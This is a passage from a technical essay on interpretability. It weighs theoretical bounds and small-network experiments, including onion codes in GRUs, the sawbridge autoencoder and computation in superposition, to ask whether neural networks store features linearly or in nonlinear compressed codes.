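### Counting bits

Counting bits instead of numbers avoids the problem of precision. There are about 3 × 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 features from a million, so specifying which 50 are active takes about 780 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that figure. If each active feature also has a strength recorded in 8 bits, the total is about 1,180 bits. A 4,096-dimensional vector with 8 bits per number holds 32,768 bits, so the choice of features would fill only 2.4% of it. Even with one bit per number, the vector could hold about five such choices.

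If the code used every bit, the vector could specify about 3,400 active features out of a million, or about 1,760 if it also stored an 8-bit strength for each one. These figures apply when all sets of active features are equally likely. Real features differ in frequency and tend to occur in groups, so a code that used those patterns would need fewer bits on average.

The same count of bits lies behind the bounds for dot products. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a minimum number of dimensions for any code, linear or nonlinear, that lets dot products detect every possible active set with a given margin:

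d ≥ log(number of possible active sets) / log(1 + 1/margin)

With base-2 logarithms, the numerator is the 780 bits. The denominator is an upper limit on the number of bits each dimension can carry while the activation vectors for different sets stay far enough apart. At the largest margin, this limit is about 3.9 bits, so at least 200 dimensions are necessary. Bangachev and colleagues show that the true minimum at that margin is higher by a factor of order log k.

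| Code | Readout | Dimensions needed | With 50 of a million features active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Dot products, every active set | Order k² log m is enough; order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary | 553,000 is enough |
| Linear | Dot products, any given active set with high probability | Order k log m is enough | 7,600 is enough for a 99% chance |
| Linear | Nonlinear, every active set | Order k log(m/k) is enough, and necessary if small errors must stay small | A constant times 495 |
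| Nonlinear | Dot products, every active set | Order k log(m/k) is enough and necessary for the largest margin | At least 200 |
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear, every active set | Bits required divided by bits per number | 98 with 8 bits per number |

A linear code read with dot products needs around 4,000 dimensions in practice, according to the normal approximation, while the bit count gives a minimum of 98 for any code. In principle, nonlinear compression could therefore reduce the number of dimensions by a factor of about 40. But a code that uses nearly every bit has no tolerance for noise, because changing one of its 98 numbers by the smallest possible step would usually produce the activation vector for a different set of features. A more robust code would need more dimensions, so the reduction would be smaller.

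### From possible codes to trained networks

These results show that linear codes don't necessarily run out of room in a large model, which undermines one simple argument for nonlinear compression. In 4,096 dimensions, dot products still work well with 50 features active, but with 200 active, about 3,300 absent features would exceed the threshold of 0.6 on every input, by the same normal approximation. Specifying 200 features out of a million takes only about 2,700 bits, so the vector could still hold the information in another form. Nonlinear methods therefore have the most potential when a layer has to keep hundreds or thousands of features active at once.

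Capacity bounds can show that a code exists, or that no code can exceed some limit, but they can't show which code training will find. In one of Bangachev and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent adjusted the query and document vectors directly, with two relevant documents per query. In theory, five dimensions are enough for any number of documents. Training with the standard sigmoid loss separated the documents correctly in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of how many there were. On the same task, training with the InfoNCE loss required more dimensions as the number of documents grew. A network has a harder problem, because it must compute its activation vectors from an input and then use them in later layers.

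## Why network design and training favour directions

Capacity bounds don't account for the computation needed to use what a layer has stored. Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons, besides the number of neurons required, to expect that networks rarely use nonlinear compression. Later layers would have to unpack the features before computing with them, and the code would be hard to find through training.

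### Reading a feature in one step

A neuron first computes the dot product of its weights and its input, so any neuron in the next layer can respond directly to a feature that has a fixed direction. Different neurons can respond with different strengths or signs.

A nonlinear code generally doesn't allow this. The three-segment code, for example, packs x and y into one number t. The best linear readout of t accounts for 79% of the variance of x but only 11% of the variance of y. To detect when y is above 0.5, a neuron would have to respond when t is between 1/6 and 1/3, between 1/2 and 2/3, or above 5/6, but one ReLU neuron can only respond on one side of a single threshold.

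Attention heads have a similar problem. They move information by taking weighted averages over positions, which works for linear features but not for packed ones. Suppose one position holds x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, so t = 0.6, and another holds x = 0.2 and y = 0.3, so t = 0.1. The two y values average 0.55, but the two t values average 0.35, which decodes to y = 0.05.

The network therefore has to unpack y before most uses. Once unpacked, y takes up a dimension of its own again, so packing saves space only in the layers between packing and unpacking. This is why Elhage and colleagues thought nonlinear compression is probably worthwhile only for storage across many layers. A good candidate would be a feature that an early layer computes and only late layers use.

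Some functions of x and y can be computed from t without unpacking it. For example, a single neuron can detect that x is at least 2/3 and y is at least 0.5, because this happens exactly when t is at least 5/6. If the condition on x is loosened to 1/3, the matching values of t form two separate intervals. A network that needed only a few convenient functions of x and y might never unpack them, though Elhage and colleagues thought it unlikely that a model would do complex computation this way.

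They also argue that linear features help a network generalize. Suppose a neuron learns to compute y from t using only examples in which x is in the middle segment, where y = 3t − 1. When x is in the top segment, the same weights give y + 1 instead of y. With a linear code, the weights learned for y would work for every value of x.

Network design and training favour linear accessibility more than linear representation. For example, the encoders in the previous section that adjust each feature's multiplier produce a nonlinear code, but the next layer can use the encoded features immediately.

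### Computing with features in superposition

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a layer can compute with features in superposition without first giving each one its own neuron, when the features are sparse and either present or absent. If every feature needed its own neuron first, superposition would also be useful mainly for storage.

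Their main task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of features, which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, with output ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1), so a million features would need about 500 billion neurons. In their construction, each neuron instead receives a random selection of the features, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1. It is active when at least two of its features are present. A linear readout gets the AND of features A and B by averaging all the neurons connected to both.

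If A and B are the only features present, all of these neurons output 1, so their average, the readout, is also 1. If only A is present, they all output 0. If A is present together with an unrelated feature C, the neurons that also receive C output 1, which is a false signal. But if each neuron has a 5% chance of receiving any given feature, only about 5% of these neurons receive C, so the readout is about 0.05. More active features would add more false signals, which is why the method needs sparsity.

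A layer's inputs can themselves be in superposition. In principle, the layer must then read each feature with a dot product and combine the results into neuron inputs. Both steps are matrix multiplications, so the network can store their product as a single matrix and never has to compute the individual feature values. If the features are stored in a nonlinear code, unpacking them includes a nonlinear step, which the network can't merge into its weights this way.

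For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons needed grows as the square root of the number of features, up to powers of that number's logarithm. Those powers matter at realistic sizes. Even when the inputs are not in superposition, the bound grows as the eighth power of the logarithm, which Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million features. The mechanism may still work in much smaller networks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

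Further computation needs more than a threshold that separates "present" from "absent". Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable by a threshold even though no single layer of neurons can make their AND separable, because the gap between present and absent can be arbitrarily small. The polynomial code in the previous section would be especially vulnerable to this problem because its margin is tiny. Hänni and colleagues therefore require every readout to be within a small error of the true value.

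Even small errors can grow from layer to layer. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues follow each computing layer with a correction layer, whose ReLUs push noisy values back towards 0 or 1. Networks of width d can then compute sparse Boolean circuits with roughly d^1.5 gates per layer, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the proof is only a sketch. The correction layers double the depth of the network, so a linear code doesn't avoid nonlinear overhead entirely.

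A wide enough layer with random weights can also make every pairwise AND linearly readable. A linear probe may therefore find a feature that the network never uses, and some of the linear readability researchers observe could come from having many nonlinear neurons, without any training pressure towards it.

### A limit that applies to every code

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a limit on how much more a nonlinear code could compute with the same number of neurons, by counting the tasks that one network design must be able to perform.

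The simplest task is to rearrange M features into a given order. Each order requires different parameters. Three features have six possible orders, so the parameters must contain at least log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. For M features the minimum grows as M log M, and for a million features it is about 18.5 million bits. The minimum grows at the same rate for computing M chosen pairwise ANDs in a given order. This growth holds even if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed fraction of the inputs, as long as that fraction is below half.

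Adler and Shavit wrote about superposition, but their bound also applies to nonlinear codes because the proof assumes nothing about activation functions, connections or how the network encodes features internally. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 8-bit entries holds about 134 million bits. A network with no other adjustable parameters could rearrange at most about 6.3 million features into any order, whatever code it used. By contrast, the number of features that an activation vector can merely represent grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

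A network with a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter needs at least on the order of √(M log M) neurons for M features. Adler and Shavit construct a network with a linear code that needs on the order of √M · log M. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, this is only about 4.5 times the minimum, so nonlinear compression could save few neurons on these tasks.

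That comparison assumes at most two active features per input. With k active features, the construction needs about k2ᵏ log m times as many neurons, where m is the number of input features. The lower bound doesn't grow with k. At k = 50 the factor 2ᵏ alone is about 10¹⁵, so the bounds don't rule out a much better code, linear or nonlinear.

Shi and colleagues stress that the lower bound also applies to a design that must be able to perform every task in the family. A network built for one fixed task can be smaller. Hänni and colleagues' network always computes the same complete set of ANDs, so it can use fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's bound without contradicting it.

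### Learning to pack and unpack

Elhage and colleagues thought nonlinear compression would probably be hard to learn because the network would have to approximate jumps precisely and match its packing and unpacking functions. Vompa similarly considers gradient-based training on discontinuous codes intractable, though not impossible. Neither tested this, but the three-segment code shows where the difficulty could come from. The table gives the average squared error, summed over x and y, for each encoder-decoder pair.

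| Encoder | Decoder | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Stores x only | Best linear decoder | 0.083 |
| Packs x and y | Best linear decoder | 0.092 |
| Stores x only | Unpacks x and y | 0.176 |
| Packs x and y | Unpacks x and y | 0.009 |

Replacing only one half of the linear code in the first row, whichever half it is, increases the error, while replacing both greatly reduces it.

The encoder and decoder must also match closely. Suppose the decoder puts the boundary between the first two segments at t = 0.4 instead of 1/3. About 7% of inputs then fall on the wrong side, and the decoded y is off by 1 for each of them. This raises the total error to 0.083, which cancels the whole advantage over the linear code.

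Gradient descent has little information about where to place a jump in the encoder's output. It moves the jump only if a tiny shift would change the error, and shifting a perfect jump slightly changes the output for almost no inputs, so the gradient is zero. If a ramp of width 0.1 replaces the jump, only the 10% of inputs that fall on the ramp provide information about where it should be.

These calculations don't prove that training would fail. Gradient descent changes the encoder and decoder together, in small steps, and some intermediate codes are useful. For instance, x + y/3 with the best nonlinear decoder does slightly better than storing only x. A large network also begins with many random neurons, and some of them might already provide part of a decoder.

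The learnability argument is strongest against extreme compression of dense features. No continuous function can assign a different number to every pair (x, y), so packing two dense features into one number always requires jumps or steep ramps. Sparse features don't always need them, since the previous section's linear code in 2k dimensions has no jumps and a nonlinear code could also vary smoothly.

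### Deriving linear features from softmax training

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation of why concepts such as gender have directions, based on the last step of a language model. At that step, the model has one vector f for the context and a fixed vector g for each token (a word or word fragment). The softmax function then makes each token's probability proportional to exp(f·g).

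In this model of language, each token corresponds to a combination of yes-or-no concepts. The context determines some of these and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" implies that the next word refers to royalty, but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

Under the softmax, the log odds between these two tokens equal f·(g_king − g_queen). Suppose the odds of male to female are 60 to 40 in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts. Then every such f must have a dot product of ln(60/40), about 0.41, with both king minus queen and man minus woman. The two differences must therefore agree in all the directions that these contexts span, which is their first theorem. The condition of constant odds holds if concepts are independent, but in real text the odds of a concept usually depend on the context. If the odds are exactly even, the dot products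 are zero and the theorem doesn't give the concept a direction.

Their second theorem doesn't require equal odds. It uses two contexts that determine the concept, one where the next word must be male and one where it must be female. Training pushes the probability of the wrong token towards zero, so the token differences keep growing. Every difference, whether king minus queen or man minus woman, is trained to separate the same two context vectors. Gradient descent on this kind of problem converges to the direction that separates the vectors by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every pair of tokens, so the differences become parallel. This tendency to reach one particular solution when many would fit equally well is called an implicit bias of gradient descent.

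The theorem assumes fixed context vectors, a simplified loss and unlimited training. Its model of language also gives every combination of concepts its own token, so a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would have room for only 17 concepts. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless found linear representations in simulations with randomly generated dependencies between concepts, and some of their predictions held in the language model LLaMA-2. Their definition of linearity is weaker than a sum of fixed contributions, because it requires a concept to shift the vector in the same direction each time but allows the size of the shift to vary.

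Identifiability theorems ask how far a network's task determines its internal vectors. A simple version follows directly from the softmax. Suppose two networks have final vectors f and f′ of the same size d, and always give every token the same probability. For each token i, compared with a reference token 0,

f·(gᵢ − g₀) = f′·(g′ᵢ − g′₀)

If the first network has d linearly independent token differences, these equations determine its final vector f as a linear function of the second network's final vector f′. But both vectors could contain the same packed number t, so this linear relation doesn't show that either network stores its features linearly.

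In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a classifier's representation is a linear function of the latent variables that produced its data, such as whether an image contains an elephant. They assume that different values of the latent variables always produce different activation vectors, that the task depends on all of these variables, and that training reaches the best possible solution. If there are more latent variables than dimensions, a linear map can satisfy the first assumption only for a restricted set of inputs, such as sparse ones.

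For example, adding an image model's vectors for an elephant and for a pink ball gave a vector similar to the one for a single picture showing both. Ten further examples gave a statistically significant result, but the same test on raw pixels did not. The test measured similarity by the angle between vectors, which ignores length, so it can't distinguish a sum from an average.

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Problem in middle layers |
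|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, first theorem | A concept has the same odds in every context that leaves it open | Token differences agree in the directions those contexts span | The softmax doesn't act on these layers directly |
| Jiang and colleagues, second theorem | Fixed context vectors, simplified loss, unlimited training | Token differences become parallel | The softmax doesn't act on these layers directly, and their vectors change during training |
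| Klindt and colleagues | Distinct vectors for distinct latent variables, all of which matter to the task; best possible solution | The representation is a linear function of the latent variables | A layer may not yet hold all the relevant information, and later layers can transform it nonlinearly |

Theorems about a network's outputs can't establish how its middle layers store features. Suppose a network holds x and y along separate directions. One block adds ReLU(x − ½) to y's direction, and a later block subtracts it. If no layer in between reads or changes either direction, the outputs are the same as they would be without these two steps, but between the two blocks the activation vector is a nonlinear function of x and y. This example doesn't compress anything, but a circuit that packs and unpacks two features could occupy the same layers with only a small effect on the outputs.

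The residual stream lets the theorems apply indirectly to some features in earlier layers. What an early layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer changes it, so if one early layer writes a feature that no later layer changes, and the feature is linear at the end, it must have been linear when it was written. This doesn't cover features that the model uses only for intermediate steps, since they need not affect the final vector directly.

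### Transformers as iterative decoders

Reading a feature in one step matters less if a network can afford several. Transformers have many layers, and Vompa cites a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that they can implement a learned form of iterative shrinkage-thresholding, a standard algorithm for recovering sparse features from a linear code. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the activation vector that the current estimates of the features would produce, and subtract it from the actual vector.
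2. Take the dot product of the remainder with each feature's direction, and add a multiple of the result to that feature's estimate.
3. Shrink the estimates towards zero, and set the smallest ones to exactly zero.

The first two steps are linear and the third acts on each number separately, so a round has the same basic form as a network layer.

The earlier example with three features in a plane shows how this helps. With features 1 and 2 both active at strength 1, the dot products followed by a ReLU gave 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Those estimates account for half of the activation vector. Taking dot products with the other half gives 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5. Adding these to the estimates and applying the ReLU again gives 0.75, 0.75 and 0. Each further round halves the remaining error, so the estimates approach the true strengths, 1, 1 and 0. The ReLU can replace the shrinking step here because the features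 are never negative.

Vompa infers that language models could hold features in denser superposition than dot products or standard SAEs can decode. Liu and colleagues' proof concerns what transformers can implement, so it isn't evidence that trained models decode features this way. A literal version of the algorithm would also need a million neurons per round for a million features, because it keeps a separate estimate for each one. A typical block in a model with 4,096 dimensions has 16,384 neurons, so a model would have to decode a small subset of its features at a time or use a more compact method.

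The code in this counter-argument is still linear. If transformers do decode iteratively, dot products may miss features that the model can use. But a nonlinear code would also have less advantage, because by the previous section's bounds, it could then reduce the number of dimensions only by a constant factor at a fixed number of bits per dimension.

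## What small networks learn when a nonlinear code would help

Elhage and colleagues suspected that networks would tend not to use nonlinear codes, but they proposed an experiment that could prove them wrong. They suggested training autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers (the bottleneck) and then try to reconstruct the input from them, on random uncorrelated data. The encoder and decoder would each have several layers, and the bottleneck would be very small. Researchers could then examine the resulting code. A brief search found no published run of this experiment.

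The toy models of storage couldn't show whether networks learn nonlinear codes, because they compute the bottleneck by multiplying the list of features by a matrix, which makes the code linear regardless of training. A multi-layer encoder removes that restriction, and uncorrelated data leaves room for a nonlinear code to do better than a linear one. If d independent inputs all have the same variance, a linear encoder and decoder with b bottleneck numbers can keep only b/d of the total variance. For two uniform numbers and a one-number bottleneck, the minimum error calculated earlier for linear encoders is 0.077, so a trained network whose error fell clearly below that would have to be using a nonlinear encoder.

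Theory doesn't yet predict which code a small network will learn. In *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes*, Das, Esser and colleagues (2026) call understanding such autoencoders "a central open problem". They analyse a one-number bottleneck with one hidden layer on each side. Changing one encoder neuron changes the input to every decoder neuron, so the two halves can't be studied separately. They derive equations for training with infinitely many neurons and prove that, over a fixed training time, the error of a network with N neurons stays within order 1/√N of the predicted error. But the bound grows exponentially with the square of that time, and the main theorems don't establish which code the network reaches.

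### The nearest published experiments

*On Zero Delay Source-Channel Coding* (2013) comes closest in its task, which is to send two independent, normally distributed numbers as one noisy number. It uses a numerical algorithm, not a neural network, to adjust the mapping from pairs to single numbers. The resulting mapping resembles a spiral drawn through the plane of possible pairs, and it outperformed a standard spiral at every noise level in the comparison. However, the algorithm started from a spiral, so it improved a nonlinear code without having to discover one.

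Whether a network learns a good nonlinear code can depend heavily on its starting weights. *Constant Curvature Curve Tube Codes for Low-Latency Analog Error Correction* (2022) reports a test on a related problem, protecting a signal against noise by mapping it to a curve. The encoder and decoder were multi-layer networks trained together with a noisy channel between them. Across many seeds, networks with random starting weights never performed nearly as well as one that started as an approximation of a hand-designed curve, and that network's weights hardly changed during training. From random starting weights, gradient descent therefore failed to find a good code that the same network could represent. This supports the worry that such codes are hard to learn, though the evidence comes from a different problem.

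*Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) uses random, sparse data, which is closer to the proposal, but its networks are much shallower. Adding a nonlinear function after the linear decoder lowered the error. The learned weights were still simple, with either perpendicular directions or one bottleneck unit for each input the network kept. A network with a single matrix on each side of the bottleneck has little scope to learn a packing code.

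### The sawbridge

Wagner and Ballé (2021), in *Neural Networks Optimally Compress the Sawbridge*, gave a deep network data that a linear code handles very badly. The sawbridge is a random curve that rises steadily from 0, drops by 1 at a random time U, and then rises back to 0:

X(t) = t before time U, and t − 1 from time U onwards

Here t runs from 0 to 1 and U is uniform over the same range. Wagner and Ballé sampled the curve at 1,024 points, so each input is a list of 1,024 numbers determined by U.

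The best linear code stores the curve's principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. Component k has variance 1/(π²k²), and the total variance is 1/6. The first component therefore captures 61% of the variance, the first ten capture 94%, and it takes 61 components to capture 99%. Wagner and Ballé prove that no finite number of components lets a linear encoder and decoder recover the continuous curve exactly. A nonlinear decoder needs only one number, the curve's average height. This equals U − ½, so the decoder can work out U and redraw the whole curve.

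The encoder and decoder each had three layers, with 100 units in every layer but the last, and used the leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs. The network rounded its bottleneck values and was trained to minimise a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and the number of bits needed to store the rounded values. The best strategy at the efficient operating points is to divide the range of U into M equal intervals, which takes log₂ M bits and leaves an error of 1/(6M). Sixteen intervals take 4 bits and leave an error of about 6% of the variance. The trained networks essentially matched this optimum, and did just as well with only one bottleneck number.

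With this strategy, halving the error requires one more bit. If the code instead rounds and stores each principal component separately, halving the error eventually doubles the number of bits.

This probably doesn't count as nonlinear compression, though. Wagner and Ballé found that a linear encoder with a nonlinear decoder performed the same as the fully nonlinear network. If we take U as the feature, U − ½ is a linear code that stores one feature in one dimension. The network learned to recover the single number behind the data and to decode it with a sharp jump in the output, but it never had to fit two independent numbers into one.

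A small change to the data exposes a limit. *Do Neural Networks Compress Manifolds Optimally?* (2022) studies the "ramp", a sawtooth curve that one random number V shifts sideways:

J(t) = ((t + V) mod 1) − ½

Because V = 0 and V = 1 give the same curve, the possible curves form a closed loop. The same kind of network does not compress this source optimally, plausibly because its encoder is continuous. Any continuous function from a loop to a single number must give the same value to some pair of opposite points, just as there are always two opposite points on the equator with the same temperature. An encoder can confine this ambiguity to a small part of the loop only by making its output change very steeply there. The two-into-one code has the same difficulty at every segment boundary.

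### Onion representations in recurrent networks

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found trained networks that store several items at once in a form that linear probes can't decode. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process a sequence one token at a time and keep all their memory in one state vector. Learned gates control how much of each new input enters the state. The task was to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. While repeating, the network received its own previous output as its next input.

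The smallest networks learned to add the tokens' vectors together at decreasing sizes. A one-number version shows how this works. Let token A be +1 and token B be −1, and multiply successive tokens by 1, 0.4 and 0.16. The sequence A, B, B then gives 1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44. Decoding takes three steps:

1. The number 0.44 is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56.
2. This is negative, so the second token is B. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16.
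3. This is negative, so the third token is B.

The method works for any ratio below 0.5, because all the later tokens together then contribute less than the current one. But no single threshold can detect the second token, because that token is A when the stored number is either above 1 or between −1 and 0.

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the decoder has to peel off one layer to reach the next. With 30 symbols, the network uses vectors in place of +1 and −1, and its output layer picks the token whose vector dominates the state. The network then receives that token as input and can remove it from the state.

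To find out which networks use this code, they edited the final state and checked whether the output changed as predicted. For the linear test, they trained a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one sequence position. They then replaced a position's coordinates with those from another sequence. In a second version, the coordinates stood for pairs of adjacent tokens. For the onion test, they scaled the old and new tokens' vectors for the position, then subtracted the old vector from the state and added the new one.

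| State size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the task | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear edit of single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear edit of adjacent pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |

At sizes 48 and 64, only the onion edit works. In the large networks, both it and the linear edits work, so the onion edit's success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the onion edit can imitate a linear code because it has a separate scale for each coordinate. The gates provide further evidence of which code each network uses. In the network with 1,024 dimensions, different gates shut sharply at different times, leaving separate coordinates for each position. In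 the network with 64, all the gates close gradually together, as the onion code requires.

An ordinary nonlinear probe didn't help much. At size 64, a multi-layer network trained to predict the whole sequence at once was right only 4% of the time, while a probe that repeatedly identified a token and subtracted its scaled vector reached 97% accuracy.

Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that received no feedback while repeating the sequence. At size 64, these solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe recovered 89% of their sequences. A mostly linear code therefore fits in 64 dimensions, so a shortage of space can't fully explain the onion code. The feedback seems to have made the onion code easier to learn or use than a linear one. At size 48, the networks without feedback performed poorly while those with feedback reached 95%, so at that size the onion code probably also saved space.

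Csordás and colleagues present the result as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, since no direction isolates a single position. But the code is linear if we treat "token A in position 2" as a feature, because the state is then approximately a sum of fixed vectors, one for each active feature. The onion edits succeed, as a linear code predicts, by adding a fixed difference that depends only on the position and the pair of tokens. The code lacks linear accessibility because the vectors for the same token in different positions are nearly parallel. The result therefore refutes the strong hypothesis only if that hypothesis includes linear accessibility.

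Numerical precision limits how many layers an onion can have. At the ratio of 0.4 used in Csordás and colleagues' hand-built model, the ninth token's weight is about 0.0007, and bf16, the 16-bit format they tested, can't represent a change that small to a number near 1. Trained networks still worked in bf16, perhaps because many coordinates hold redundant copies. More fundamentally, an onion code restricts the order of access. It suits recall in forward or reverse order, but to retrieve only the seventh token, a network would first have to remove the tokens with larger weights.

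### Two neurons that memorise name pairs

An even smaller example comes from an informal 2026 experiment, in which a network decides whether a first name and a last name belong to the same famous athlete from a list of eight. The researchers found that two neurons are enough for a list of any length, provided no name appears in more than one pair. Each first name gets a different score, and its last name gets the opposite score. If Babe is +1, Ruth −1, Peyton +2 and Manning −2, then "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" add up to 0, while "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. One ReLU detects positive totals and another detects negative ones, and the network rejects a pair if either is active.

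The researchers had first designed a different network by hand, in which each neuron raises the scores of half of the athletes. That design needs six neurons for eight athletes and 12 for 64. When they trained a six-neuron network, it learned a mixture in which some neurons raise the scores of valid pairs and others cancel scores.

They then trained networks with only two leaky ReLU neurons. Training reliably found the cancelling solution when they started the scores at negative values. From other starting points, it could find that solution only with help escaping poor ones, such as an aggressive learning-rate schedule or the randomness of training on small batches. To test stability, they added random noise to every weight in proportion to its size. Noise of about 10% was enough to reduce accuracy, though further training restored perfect accuracy. Recovery became harder as the noise increased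 beyond that.

A simple calculation suggests why 10% noise is too much. If the scores run from 1 to 8, the smallest total for a wrong pair is 1. Noise of 10% on the two largest scores typically shifts their total by about 1.1, enough to confuse a valid pair with a wrong one. Longer lists need finer distinctions, so the claim that two neurons can memorise any number of pairs holds only with unlimited precision.

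This is also a linear code with a nonlinear decoder, since the total is a weighted sum of the names present. Every valid pair produces a total of zero, so a later layer could use the total to detect that the athlete is famous but not to identify the athlete.

### Linear codes under a different loss

Other small networks fit in more features with a linear code when the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, is changed. In another informal experiment, researchers trained a network with no nonlinear function to store 100 features in two dimensions. On each input one feature was the target, with a strength between 0 and 1, and any others present had strengths below 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target. When each feature was presented alone, its own readout was the highest for 31 of the 100, even though over 99% of training inputs had included at least one other feature.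 The number rose above 50 when the training inputs contained only the target.

If 100 directions of equal length are evenly spaced around a circle, each has a larger dot product with itself than with any other. But its nearest neighbours are only 3.6° away, so when it is active, reading along either of them gives 99.8% of its strength, even if the neighbour's own feature is absent. This loss ignores those false signals, which an ordinary reconstruction loss would penalise. By selecting the target, the loss does part of what a nonlinear decoder would otherwise have to do. A critic objected that this makes the task much easier than the one real networks face, where later layers also have to detect which features are absent. The researchers accepted that the setting differs, but thought that real models might have effective ways of coping with heavy interference.

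A more demanding task uses 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 functions. Each input feature is active 2% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1, and the network must output the ReLU of every feature. Braun and colleagues introduced this task in 2025, but Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the original network succeeded through a shortcut that mixed features into the target outputs, not by sharing neurons between features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the shortcut and compared losses in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*.

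The network computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest when trained with the usual squared error, but computed all 100 about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. For example, getting one feature right and missing another by 1 gives a total squared error of 1, which is better than the 1.125 from missing both by 0.75. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.63, so missing both by 0.75 is better. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly. Under the fourth-power loss, a network that handled only half of the features would have about 28 times the error of the trained one.

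Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features, so two features share about half a neuron on average. The output layer computes each feature's output mainly from the neurons in its set. When they moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature with a set of the same size, the second feature's output was always the highest. They also rebuilt the network from the sets and three adjustable numbers, with only 13% more loss than the original. Random sets, adjusted to reduce their overlaps, worked almost as well as the learned ones.

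*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) classifies this solution as a linear readout, which it must be because the output layer is a single matrix. The experiment therefore can't show that training tends to produce linear codes when the architecture also allows nonlinear ones. It does show that a network's failure to store more features than neurons may be due to the loss rather than the limits of linear codes. A researcher who had tried only squared error might have concluded that the network needed a nonlinear code to store more.

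A tight bottleneck doesn't necessarily encourage nonlinear decoding. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), autoencoders with a ReLU in the decoder learned correlated features. With fewer than six bottleneck dimensions, they arranged the features in a circle, as a purely linear autoencoder would. With six or more, they used pairs of opposite directions, which need the ReLU. This is probably because a few directions can capture much of the variation in features that rise and fall together.

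### Conditions that the nonlinear cases share

In the sawbridge, the onion and the name memory, the important nonlinearity is in the decoder. Each code can be written as a weighted sum of suitable features, and none of these networks had to learn anything like the rounding step that makes the two-into-one code nonlinear. These networks are evidence that training can find decoders that a linear probe would miss, but much weaker evidence that training finds nonlinear compression.

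All three networks also had few dimensions or neurons and only a few things to store at once: one random number, up to nine tokens, or two names. The decoder had a narrow task that suited the code: redrawing a curve, repeating tokens in a fixed order, or accepting or rejecting a pair. This fit between task and code seems to matter a lot, because GRUs of the same size learned a mostly linear code when removing the feedback made peeling impossible.

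The experiment that Elhage and colleagues proposed would remove most of these advantages, because independent inputs have no single underlying number, no natural order and no yes-or-no answer that could replace them. If the networks did not learn a nonlinear code, researchers would have to try many random starts, and also start some networks from a hand-built packing code, to find out why. If training kept the hand-built code but never found it from random weights, the difficulty would be in finding the code. If training replaced it with a linear code that had lower error, the nonlinear code would be worse for that task.

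### From small networks to large ones

The onion code disappeared as the GRUs grew, but Csordás and colleagues caution against inferring that large models have no use for anything similar, because a language model also has far more features to store. Dividing a network's dimensions by k log(m/k), the quantity from the capacity bounds, gives a rough measure of how much room the network has. For nine active features out of 270 (30 tokens in nine positions), the quantity is about 31, so the ratio is about 2 for the GRU with 64 dimensions and about 8 for the one with 256. The ratio is also about 8 for the earlier example of a language model layer, with 50 of a million features active in 4,096 dimensions. With 200 active features, it falls to 2.4, close to that of the smallest GRUs.

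This comparison ignores constant factors and differences between the tasks, and the figures of 50 and 200 are only illustrative. But it shows that the number of dimensions alone is a poor guide to the pressure to compress.

Architecture also matters, because a GRU must carry the whole sequence in one state, while a transformer can use attention to look back at earlier positions. A transformer also receives its previous output only when it starts on the next token. To decode an onion representation in a single pass, it would need at least one layer to remove each item, unless it could remove several together. Csordás and colleagues think similar codes could arise in transformers, but they didn't test any.

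Experiments on small networks may also underestimate what training can find. Two neurons needed favourable starting values to learn the cancelling code, and such values are more likely to occur somewhere in a block with thousands of neurons. But in a language model, many later layers may read the same feature for different purposes. A code that works for only one of those layers would be much less useful there than in a network trained to repeat nine tokens.

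## Features in trained transformers that first looked nonlinear

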